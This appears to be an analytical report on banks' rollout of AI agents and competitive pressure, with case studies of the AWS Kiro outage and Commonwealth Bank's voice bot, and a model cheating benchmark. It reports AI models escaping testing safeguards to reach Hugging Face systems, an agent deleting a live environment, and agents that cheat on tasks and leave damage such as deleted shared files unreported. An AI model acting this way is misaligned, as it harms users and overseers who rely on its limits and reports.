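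The 2006 and 2013 cases also show that guidance is an awkward way to stop a race. The Senate subcommittee blamed regulators for issuing guidance on mortgages instead of enforceable rules with clear deadlines. With leveraged loans, examiners enforced the guidance firmly enough to change what large banks did, and critics objected that the agencies had in effect made a rule without following the required procedure. A binding rule avoids both problems, but it usually takes longer to write, and the mortgage guidance was already late.

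### The case against common limits

Critics of both sets of guidance argued that a common limit would block sound loans as well as bad ones, which is almost unavoidable. Some of the borrowers behind the 33 percent of lending that Washington Mutual expected to give up would probably have repaid, and a company with steady subscription income can carry more debt than a builder whose sales rise and fall with the economy. The sound loans blocked have to be weighed against the losses avoided. For pay-option loans, the Senate subcommittee found that billions of dollars of the loans Washington Mutual made while it delayed adopting the guidance later suffered significant losses. No similar figure exists for the leveraged loans that banks turned down after 2014, so the claim that the guidance blocked much sound lending is plausible but unmeasured.

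The criticism that limits move risk out of regulators' sight is better supported, because Kim and colleagues documented the shift to nonbanks. Instead of loosening the limits on banks, regulators could extend similar limits to nonbanks, if they have the legal authority, or restrict how much banks lend to nonbanks that make the risky loans.

In June 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr argued for strict bank regulation, saying that it also restrains risk among nonbanks. He warned that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could produce a credit "sugar high" and encourage excessive risk-taking (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Barr*). His argument is consistent with the finding that nonbanks borrowed more from banks as their own lending grew. If nonbanks depend on banks for money, a regulator can influence them by controlling what banks lend them.

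Looser bank rules may therefore fail to bring risky lending back to banks, where examiners can see it. In September 2026, experts interviewed for *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026) said that proposed changes to US capital rules could make financing private credit (direct loans to companies from nonbank investment funds) more attractive to banks. Banks would then have more money at risk in this lending, while nonbanks would still choose the borrowers.

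## Large banks and the rollout of AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Lawsuits and official inquiries eventually made public what managers at Countrywide, Fannie Mae and Citigroup had written about the companies' risks. Banks' internal records on AI agents are still mostly private, so the evidence comes from surveys, news reports and the banks' own statements. This evidence shows fairly well how many banks have deployed agents and what the agents do. It is weaker on why banks deployed them, and weakest on whether anyone inside the banks objected.

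### How many banks use agents

In June 2026 the Reuters journalist Phoebe Seers cited a survey in which 52 percent of finance firms were already using agentic AI, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). That figure combines the 29 percent of surveyed firms that were only running pilots with the 23 percent that had gone further.

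The sample also leaned toward newer companies, with responses from 203 fintechs (financial firms built around technology) and 149 traditional institutions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Digital Today. Of the traditional institutions, which are the better guide to large banks, 45 percent had adopted agents or were piloting them, compared with 57 percent of the fintechs.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat their customers, published newer figures in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on October 26, 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 84 (80 percent) had deployed agents. The share among all 196 would be 43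 percent if none of the other 91 firms had deployed agents and 89 percent if all of them had. Firms with agents may have been more likely to answer detailed questions about them, so 80 percent is probably somewhat high.

The regulators also asked how much the agents could do without a person. Firms could give more than one answer.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80 percent |
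| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46 percent |
| Act alone in some cases and need approval in others | 22 percent |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2 percent |

Two percent of 105 firms is only two firms. At the other end, a system that only supports a person's decision is hardly an agent in the strict sense, because it takes no action itself. The 46 percent of firms whose agents act within set rules gives a better idea of how many let agents take action.

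A different survey seems to contradict this. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The two results may still describe similar firms, because an agent that closes routine complaints under fixed rules has some autonomy, but not what the UK regulators would call broad autonomy. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises taking banks' adoption claims "with a pinch of salt" because there is no clear definition and no agreed way to measure the returns.

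Companies that sell technology to banks tend to report the highest numbers. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports that Finastra, an IT supplier, found that 99 percent of UK financial firms used AI of some kind. The regulators put the share at 86 percent. The regulators' surveys make it hard to see a trend in autonomy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 2 percent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, while the 2026 figure was 2 percent of firms.

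### Back-office work, customers and trading

Most of these agents do internal work that customers don't see. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types at the UK firms, and the Cambridge researchers found that four of the five leading uses of AI in finance were in the back office. In software engineering, 42 percent of firms had fully deployed AI and another 33 percent were developing it.

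A bank would have reason to use coding agents even if it had no rivals, because they lower its costs whatever other banks do. Few customers would change banks because of them. In the two-firm race described earlier, by contrast, a firm gained from deploying early only by taking business from its competitor. Widespread use of coding agents is therefore poor evidence that banks are adopting them defensively.

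These agents can still expose a bank to more risk than it intended. The Cambridge researchers warned that AI now produces so much code, so quickly, that manual review is becoming less effective. A bank could still require a person to check every change while those checks grew weaker. Something similar happened at UBS, where the limits stayed in force but the measures behind them did not capture the danger in super-senior CDOs.

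British banks moved early toward agents that deal with customers. In December 2025, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA as they prepared trials with retail customers. NatWest was testing agents that investigate complaints. Lloyds had announced a pilot among its employees, aimed at helping customers manage their money. Its chief data officer said savings could one day move into tax-free accounts automatically if customers agreed beforehand. Starling planned a tool that would turn a customer's budget into standing orders and spending trackers. JPMorgan, which was using agents for back-office work, declined to comment on any plans for customer use.

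Reuters called this a race, and Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected early products to reach the market "in earnest" at the start of 2026. Adoption was slow for a race. By October, only 16 percent of the firms in the regulators' full survey used agents for automated customer communications, and 34 percent either used them or planned to. A bank that prepares its trial with the regulator is also unlikely to be hiding a breach of its own limits, although the FCA's involvement does not make the agents safe.

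Banks have been more cautious about letting agents move money. No more than 9 percent of the UK firms expected to use them within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report. Seers reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference of central bankers in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, but warned that this could change quickly.

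*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders think agents are far from replacing them, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have jobs to protect, but their employers' rules are similarly cautious. These firms compete directly in a business that rewards speed, so fear of rivals ought to be strong. Either each firm is keeping to its limits because the others are too, as in the version of the race where both sides can safely wait, or none of them expects agents to trade well enough yet.

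Five large US banks (JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley) have also restricted or blocked outside AI agents used by their customers. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, explains that banks struggle to distinguish actions a customer has authorised from those of a rogue agent. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned in October 2026 that customers who let an outside agent into their accounts must take responsibility for that decision, according to the Chinese financial news report *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (财联社, 2026).

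Banks also have a commercial reason to keep out other companies' agents, so their refusal is weaker evidence of caution than it might seem. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could constantly compare interest rates and move customers' money out of checking accounts, which pay about 0.1 percent on average, into accounts paying between 3.3 and 5 percent. A customer with $10,000 would gain roughly $320 to $490 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called that worry completely overblown, 财联社 reported. Whether or not he is right, a bank that refuses other companies' agents can still deploy its own too soon.

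### What executives say about falling behind

PwC, a professional services firm, surveyed 308 US business executives in April 2025, and 46 percent said they were concerned that their company might be falling behind competitors in adopting AI agents. The survey also found that 73 percent expected their use of agents to give them a significant competitive advantage within a year. The respondents came from many industries, and just over half were directors rather than vice-presidents or top executives.

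PwC sells agent software and advice, and it treated the executives' doubts as obstacles to overcome. Cybersecurity was one of their top two challenges, at 34 percent, but PwC called these answers mostly "safe excuses" and told companies to "get off the bench". Only 20 percent of the executives trusted agents with financial transactions. This low trust is a reason to wait, but a firm that read only the 46 percent figure would see good reason to hurry.

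Computing's *AI adoption accelerates despite fears of an AI winter, says research* reported on a survey of more than 1,500 executives worldwide by Capgemini, which sells AI services. Two-thirds feared being left behind strategically if competitors got ahead in scaling up AI. An executive could have this fear while believing that no competitor had got ahead. The fear also concerned AI in general, which includes many systems that take no actions.

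Executives' forecasts suggest that most of their companies would lose little by waiting to deploy AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, paid for by research funders rather than AI suppliers. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percent a year.

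The executives gave those forecasts before the more capable agents of later 2026 appeared, and a few firms may expect much more than the average. Firms may also fear falling behind more than their expected gains would suggest, since the market penalty in Meng's model can be severe even when a firm falls only slightly behind. But without some such penalty, a bank that expects to gain 1.4 percent in three years would have no reason to accept a risk it considers too large.

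A more useful survey question would be, "In the past year, has your company put an AI agent into use after its risk or security staff advised against it?" PwC's published results do not include such a question. The survey could then ask whether the agent broke a written limit and what reason the executive who approved it gave. A "yes" to the first question alone would not show that the deployment was premature, since the company might have fixed the problem before launch, or its board might have openly accepted the risk.

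Such a survey would also have to include risk staff, because an executive who overruled them has reason to forget doing so. Its sponsor would matter too, since a company that sells AI agents would want few "yes" answers and one that sells security products would want many.

### Pressure from investors and inside banks

In May 2026, American Banker's *Pressure, FOMO* (short for "fear of missing out") reported that some large US banks were rolling out AI too fast. An unnamed former banker said that at banks with venture investments in AI companies, private equity firms were pushing directors to adopt technologies that "have yet to be fully vetted". Shareholders and analysts were also demanding efficiency and a return on spending. According to the former banker, this pressure passed down to technology managers, who had to buy and use AI models without the usual due diligence and testing.

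If accurate, this account is the closest public evidence comes to showing a bank exceeding its risk tolerance, because a model that skips a bank's tests may carry more risk than the bank has decided to accept. But the account rests on one person, now an executive at a technology company that works with banks. The article names no bank, model or document that would allow a check, and does not report whether the risk function objected or agreed to shorten the tests.

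The pressure in this account also comes mainly from investors. In Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's terms, it is mostly institutional, because a bank that held back would look abnormal to people whose support it needs. Keri Smith, who leads banking data and AI work at the consultancy Accenture, told American Banker that banks felt "competitive pressure", but went on to describe anxiety about keeping up with the new products that technology partners were releasing almost every week.

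Suppliers add to this pressure directly. Ni (2026) reports in *Stop prompting, start delegating* that the head of banking at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told bankers at a New York banking conference in June 2026 that the future was agents operating autonomously alongside employees. A supplier has reason to want every bank to adopt agents quickly, whether or not any bank is losing customers to a rival.

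Employees described pressure from their own managers. A software development leader at a large bank wrote anonymously that colleagues were promising to finish two-quarter projects within a month and "completely ignoring quality". On Reddit, a programmer at a large bank wrote that "embracing AI" was a goal for the year. Another user replied that they had been given the same goal while repairing damage caused by AI that somebody had added to a process without understanding the risks. Anyone can write posts like these, and people who are unhappy with a new system are more likely to do so. The posts are better evidence of poor work than of a decision to accept too much risk.

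American Banker also quoted an executive at Lightrun, a company that sells debugging software, who said that JPMorgan tied AI use to performance reviews for its 65,000 engineers. The claim is secondhand, and Lightrun benefits when banks worry about AI-written code. If it is true, engineers who think an agent is unsafe for some task have a personal reason to use it anyway. But rewarding AI use does not by itself let engineers skip the bank's tests.

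### Announcements that run ahead of deployment

Some banks seem to be doing less than they claim. Theo Lau, a former banker who co-founded the advisory firm Unconventional Ventures, told American Banker that banks were announcing more than they were running, and that many were stuck in "pilot purgatory". Lau described the appeal of spending $2 million to announce something impressive and perhaps lift the share price for a day. Researchers at Evident AI, which ranks banks on their use of AI, wrote that banks had promised investors billions of dollars in benefits that their current projects could not deliver.

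A bank that exaggerates its use of AI agents may be taking less risk than it appears to, since an agent it has announced but barely uses can't lose much money. But the exaggeration can push other banks to adopt. In the earlier example, each of five firms adopts once enough others have. If their thresholds are zero, two, two, three and four, the first firm adopts and nobody follows.

Now suppose one of the firms with a threshold of two announces a pilot as if it were a full deployment. The other firm with that threshold counts two adopters and joins. The firm with a threshold of three then counts three and joins, and the last firm counts four and does the same. The firm that exaggerated now has four real adopters around it, so it adopts in earnest, and the misleading announcement has raised the number of adopters from one to five.

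The example assumes that banks believe one another's announcements, and a bank that employs people from its competitors may have reason to doubt them. The example also helps explain why the loose definitions matter. A bank that hears that 52 or 80 percent of financial firms have agents may conclude that it is far behind, even though more than half of the firms counted in the first figure were only running pilots and some of those in the second used agents only to support people's decisions. To compare itself properly, the bank would need to know what the other firms' agents are allowed to do.

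### Risk staff who slow deployment

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with large international banks, smaller and UK-focused banks, and insurers. According to the Bank's summary, the firms' risk functions were still cautious about AI, which could delay its deployment. Participants disagreed about whether this caution was appropriate. Some of the delay came from a shortage of people who understood the technology, and some from firms wanting to prove fully that they were meeting their supervisors' expectations.

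This is evidence against the idea that banks are rushing past their own checks. Countrywide matched its rivals despite its chief risk officer's warnings, whereas the risk staff at these firms seem to be delaying systems that the business side wants. But the Bank called the meetings to learn what was holding back adoption, which invited participants to mention obstacles. They also spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so outsiders can't tell whether the cautious firms included the ones American Banker's critics had in mind.

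Several participants thought their firms' usual way of approving models could not continue as agents spread. Model risk staff normally try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is less practical with large AI models. Participants suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. This could be a sound improvement, or it could be a way of relaxing a standard because the business side is tired of waiting, much as a board may raise a limit after the business has exceeded it. Which one it is depends on whether the risk staff agree the new tests catch as much as the old ones did, and whether they can still refuse an agent that fails.

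Low trust in agents is also consistent with restraint. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in many industries. *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that 6 percent of companies fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own, 43 percent trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised or noncore work. The survey's sponsors, Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato, sell products that help companies deploy agents. They therefore had little reason to want a finding of low trust, though Workato could offer its software as the remedy.

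Only 12 percent of those leaders said their risk and governance controls for agents were fully in place, and 9 percent of organisations had fully deployed agents. All of the 9 percent could have been among the 12 percent, so these figures don't prove that companies were deploying agents before they were ready. That would require knowing how many firms had fully deployed agents without finished controls. About half of the organisations were only piloting or exploring agents, and a company may run a pilot partly to find out what controls it needs.

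Some banks pulled back after a security incident, which is a stronger sign of restraint. Earlier in 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and got into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. By November, several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They were separating agents from critical systems, denying them access to passwords, limiting how long they could run, and preparing backup plans in case they had to shut one down. One source said the Hugging Face incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the newest models.

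Public news of this kind should end an informational cascade more easily than a race between rivals, so the banks' response fits a cascade, or ordinary caution, better than a race. The response was partial, since the banks restricted their agents but did not give them up. Reuters also relied on unnamed sources who did not identify the banks. The new controls suggest that some banks had given agents more access than they now consider wise. Those banks may have misjudged the danger. The access would count as exceeding their risk tolerance only if it had broken a limit or somebody had objected at the time.

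### Whether banks have exceeded their own limits

Banks may misjudge agents partly because they know too little about the models inside them. 凤凰网 reported that only 24 percent of the firms in the UK regulators' 2026 survey said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. Investors in CDOs similarly relied on rating agencies before 2007. Outside suppliers also provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, so one supplier's mistake could mislead risk staff at many firms at once, even if none of them were under competitive pressure.

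Some firms might also exceed a limit without noticing. Although 94 percent of the UK firms that completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leaks, or periodic reviews of their systems. A policy might forbid an agent from reading customers' account records, but without monitoring, the bank may not learn that the agent has read them until something goes wrong.

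Surveys by PwC and Capgemini suggest that fear of rivals influences companies' plans, but neither links that fear to a particular deployment at a bank. The evidence that banks exaggerate their use of agents is stronger, since it comes from both independent observers and the regulators' breakdown by level of autonomy. No named bank in this evidence has clearly exceeded its own risk tolerance with an agent, though an unnamed former banker in American Banker alleges something close to that. The caution in trading and the complaints about slow risk staff suggest that such breaches are not yet common among large banks.

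An examiner could test the allegation using a bank's own records. Banks normally list the models they use and the date the risk function approved each one, and the examiner could compare those dates with the dates when agents began working on live systems. An agent that started before its approval, with no recorded exception, would be a breach. If the business side had asked for an exception, its request should include a reason. If that reason was a competitor's launch, the request would be the first good evidence of a bank doing with agents what Countrywide did with loans.

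## Two rollouts outside the risk-limit system: Amazon and Commonwealth Bank

Amazon and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia have both had an AI rollout go wrong in public, so more is known about their decisions than about those of most US and British banks. Amazon was deciding what its engineers could let a coding agent do, and Commonwealth Bank was deciding how many people it needed to answer its phones. Neither had a numerical limit to exceed, so evidence that either company exceeded its own risk tolerance would have to come from broken rules, staff objections, or what managers wrote before the failure.

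### The outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents computing power and storage to other companies, and Cost Explorer shows them what they are spending on AWS. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives an approximate date of December 15.

Two other outages are easy to confuse with this one. A much larger AWS failure in October 2025 disrupted Fortnite, Roblox and Reddit, but PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* attributes it to an error in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site, which is not part of AWS, went down for nearly six hours.

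The Financial Times reported the December outage in February 2026. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running software and settings that the service depended on. Engineers often do this with unused test systems, but on a live system, customers lose the service until the rebuilding is finished.

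Two safeguards should have prevented this. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*. Two people also normally had to approve its changes. But Kiro worked with the permissions of the engineer operating it, and that engineer had more access than intended, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of a report in The Verge. The engineer may have approved the deletion without realising what it would do, or turned off the authorisation requests.

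### Amazon's explanation

Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or without one. It described the outage as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customers had contacted it about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim that AI tools had caused a second AWS outage.

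Amazon is probably right about the permissions, but excess access can be far more dangerous with an agent. Suppose one account in a hundred has too much access, and deleting a live environment costs $100,000. If engineers try this by mistake in one task out of 100,000, the expected loss is one cent per task. If an agent tries it in one task out of 1,000, the expected loss is a dollar per task. These rates are invented, and nobody has published Kiro's. But if an agent mistakenly tries to delete live environments more often than people do, a company has to tighten its permissions before letting the agent use them.

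Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon built Kiro and would rather blame an access setting than its own product. The Financial Times' sources were unnamed employees who may have disliked the tool or the pressure to use it. But the two accounts mostly agree on what happened, and differ mainly on whether to blame the agent.

### The new review rules

After the December outage, AWS added training and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The peer review addresses the weak point directly, because a second person now has to look at the access an engineer is getting, which the agent inherits.

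Amazon disputes a March 2026 report of a stricter rule. Its retail business had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, including the one that took down its shopping site. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a repost of the Financial Times' article, the briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. It added in a public statement that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

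The same note listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note came after the outages, so it shows only that Amazon had found a gap in its controls, not that anyone had known about the gap and gone ahead anyway. If a manager had written the same thing before the tools went into use, it would resemble the warnings that Countrywide's chief risk officer sent about its loans.

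Ordinary error explains the December outage better than rivalry does. An access error let Kiro's changes go through without the usual two sign-offs, and there is no record that anyone decided to waive the rule. Competition may still have influenced how widely Amazon's engineers were using such tools. In its two public statements, Amazon mentions neither a competitor nor an internal target for AI use. Such a target would be evidence of pressure from managers, but a company could set one either to save money or to keep up with Microsoft or Google.

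### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot was handling calls. Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025) put the bank's planned cuts at 90 jobs, including these 45. The bank was removing people before it was clear that the bot could do their work. Deploying an AI agent too early raises the same problem, although a voice bot that only answers questions is not strictly an agent.

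Commonwealth Bank said its AI bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but its staff disagreed. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, calls were rising, and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, in August because the bank would not be open about call volumes.

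The bank's reversal became public on August 21. According to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, the bank said that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised, let the affected employees stay, move to another job in the bank or leave, and began reviewing its internal processes.

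The bank's admission was about the jobs, and the bank did not say in its statement whether calls had risen. The Market Online reported the rise as fact, while Bloomberg attributed the claim to the union. The bank and the union could both be partly right, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week off the staff while total calls grow by more than that for another reason, such as a change in interest rates.

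In its statement, the bank also mentions an assessment of the jobs but no test of the bot. It does not say whether it tried running the phone lines with 45 fewer people before announcing the cuts. It is unclear whether the main figure, a reduction of 2,000 calls, had already happened. Bloomberg reported that the bank said it had, whereas The Market Online reported that the bank expected it.

The published reduction of 2,000 calls a week does not support cutting all 45 jobs. It comes to about nine calls per person per working day, which would fill a seven-and-a-half-hour day only if each call took about 50 minutes. If a call and the work that followed took ten minutes, the reduction would free about nine people. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later, or the 45 may have had other duties.

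The bank could have cheaply tested whether the remaining staff would cope by moving the 45 people to other work for two months, including a busy period, and watching waiting times and overtime. If the remaining staff coped, it could have cut the jobs. The test would have cost about two months of the 45 people's wages, less the value of their other work.

Competition seems to explain little of this. The bank justified the cuts by citing its investment in AI and better service, and the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, called them "a cynical cost-cutting exercise", according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. Neither explanation depends on pressure from a competitor. The better-supported explanation is that the bank misjudged how much work the bot would take over. It might have been trying to impress investors with its use of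 AI, but nothing in its public statements supports that.

The staff answering the phones seem to have noticed the error first, and the bank reversed the cuts only after their union went to a tribunal. A bank with less unionised staff might have completed the cuts and learned of the error from its customers. The reversal came within weeks, which limited the damage. If the 45 workers had left, the bank would have had to recruit and train replacements while the queues grew.

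### How much a firm gains by hurrying

Two failures are weak evidence about rollouts in general, since successful ones rarely make the news. Software development offers better evidence because it leaves detailed records, and it is also the most common use of agents at banks.

Some companies put direct pressure on their engineers to use AI. Shopify made using AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests (proposed code changes that become part of the product) per engineer. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

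The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI, and rose further as they used it more. Part of the increase occurred among all developers in the same months, whether or not they used the tools, so the researchers could not be sure that AI caused that part. Their main estimate is that AI raised each user's output by about 50 percent over what it would have been without the tools.

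These results also suggest how much a firm loses by waiting. Three months after developers began using AI, their output averaged 1.32 times its earlier level, and after nine months it averaged 1.41 times. If those averages held elsewhere, a firm that started six months after its rival would be about 6 percent behind when the rival reached its ninth month. But the heaviest users roughly tripled their output while the lightest gained nothing, so how much a firm's developers use the tools may matter more than how early it starts.

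Finished products also increase less than code does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI. Coding activity rose by 40 percent with tools that complete lines of code, by 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 percent with autonomous ones. But the 180 percent rise led to only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases, as MIT Sloan reported. An executive who assumed that releases had grown as much as coding activity would overestimate the gain sixfold.

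The economists attribute this gap to the work that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows what this implies. If *A* is the work done with AI, *H* is the remaining human work, both start at 1, and they matter equally:

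output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Raising *A* by 180 percent, to 2.8, while *H* stays at 1 increases output by 24 percent. Even unlimited AI work would increase it by only 26 percent. But if the firm also raises *H* by a quarter, output increases by 53 percent. Assuming equal weights, a firm that already has plenty of AI-written code gains more from adding people to test and approve it than from producing more code.

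A firm racing a rival benefits from hurrying only if the business it takes from that rival is worth more than the expected cost of failure. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. This suggests that the extra software attracted few new customers overall. There could still have been a race, because one company's app could have taken users from another's without changing the total. To find out, researchers would need to compare firms in the same market that adopted agents at different times.

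### What faster work does to checking

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid. This counts against the idea that a rushed rollout soon produces a lot of broken software. Developers were also no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes went in.

But human review did not keep up. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review grew from covering about 19 percent of changes to 84 percent. The table applies the human-review figures to every 100 changes the company used to make.

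| What human reviewers did | Before, out of 100 changes | April 2026, out of 310 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more changes than before, yet the number that no person looked at rose about ninefold. Some of those were probably routine, and automated reviewers may catch errors that tired people miss. However, reverts reveal only problems that somebody notices and decides to undo, so they would not reflect an undiscovered security hole or code that will be hard to change in two years. The researchers therefore ruled out a sudden drop in quality, but quality could still be declining more slowly.

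Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have caused it. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the review rate fell below 30 percent. It was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so automation does not explain all of the difference.

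A firm can therefore face pressure to weaken a control even without a rival. Once agents write code faster than people can check it, human review delays every change, and a manager who has promised to double output has reason to let more changes through without it. The company in He and colleagues' study did this openly, adding automated review and, later, automatic approval. Any firm may change its risk tolerance if its risk staff agree that the new checks are good enough, but if nobody at this company asked them, its tolerance changed without a decision to change it.

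The company's count of merged pull requests did not capture this shift. Monthly spending on one of its two main AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Since the company had generous budgets and many new projects, He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for other firms.

### Differences between the models a firm might buy

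The harm from a premature rollout also depends on which model runs the agent. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats when it takes a shortcut that appears to complete the task but defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was told to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Kiro reportedly did something similar.

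Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

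The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rates in everyday work should be much lower. If one task in a hundred offered a similar opportunity, a firm could expect about one incident per 10,000 tasks with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 63 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two firms that deploy different models on the same day with the same controls could therefore face very different risks, and a firm that knows only that its rival has an agent cannot tell how much risk the rival has accepted.

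The table also shows what a firm might gain by waiting for a better model. In the two-firm race described earlier, deploying early carried an expected failure cost of 3, above the firm's limit of 2. If that cost was for an agent running on Claude Opus 5, and it fell in proportion to the cheating rate, moving to Claude Opus 5.5 would reduce it to about 0.9, which is within the limit. These estimates are rough, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Agents can also fail without cheating, as when the Amazon engineer followed a tool's mistaken advice from an outdated wiki.

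Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its rankings of models differ depending on which danger it tests. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. A bank that wants an agent to answer customers' emails might therefore reasonably choose a different model from a bank that wants one to clean up its servers.

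## How bank supervisors have responded to AI agents

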